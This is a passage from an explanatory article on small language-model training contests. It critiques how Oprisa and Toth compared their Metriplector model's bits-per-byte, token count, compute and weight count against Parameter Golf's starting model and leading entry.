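BabyLM also limits training text, but to about the amount a child might encounter. Its organisers rank models on tests of grammar and language understanding, so it has no running record of test loss in nats to compare with the other contests.

### A borrowed leaderboard number

Contest scores are public, and researchers have begun to cite them alongside their own results. Oprisa and Toth compared their language model with Parameter Golf's starting model and the leading entry at the time. Their physics-inspired design uses a recurrence instead of attention to pass information along the text.

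| | *Metriplector* | Starting model | Leader when they wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPB | 1.182 | 1.224 | 1.119 |
| Weights, as they list them | 18.5 million | 9.8 million | not listed |
| Training tokens | 2.0 billion | 7.2 billion | not listed |
| Training time | 2.6 hours on one GH200 | 10 minutes on eight H100s | not listed |

The paper's abstract reports 1.182 BPB with 3.6 times fewer training tokens than a GPT baseline. Both numbers are right, but the baseline was a poor choice for measuring data efficiency. It was trained on hundreds of tokens per weight, far more than a model of its size can use well, so another model could train on much less text with little increase in test loss.

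Oprisa and Toth say they didn't match compute. Their model took 156 GPU-minutes, against the contest's limit of 80, and processed tokens about seven times more slowly on each chip. But it trained on fewer tokens, and the $6ND$ rule gives it a lower FLOP count than the starting model. If every weight is used once per token, their model used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, which is half the starting model's total by their own figures, or a third if that model had 16 million weights.

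The count of 9.8 million also looks doubtful. At eight bits per weight, a model of that size would leave more than a third of the file empty. Six-bit weights saved 4 MB, which implies a count of 16 million instead. If 16 million is right, the two models are close in size.

The scores differ in other ways. Oprisa and Toth label the starting model's score as measured after rounding the weights, but don't label their own that way. Their model reads 512 tokens at a time, half the starting model's window, which should hurt its score. With sliding-window scoring alone, the starting model would have closed 0.032 of the 0.042 BPB gap. The leader's score of 1.119 was also out of date within weeks, as the record fell to 1.058.

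A fair test would train a Transformer with 18.5 million weights for 156 GPU-minutes on the same text, store both models at the same precision, and score them with the same code.
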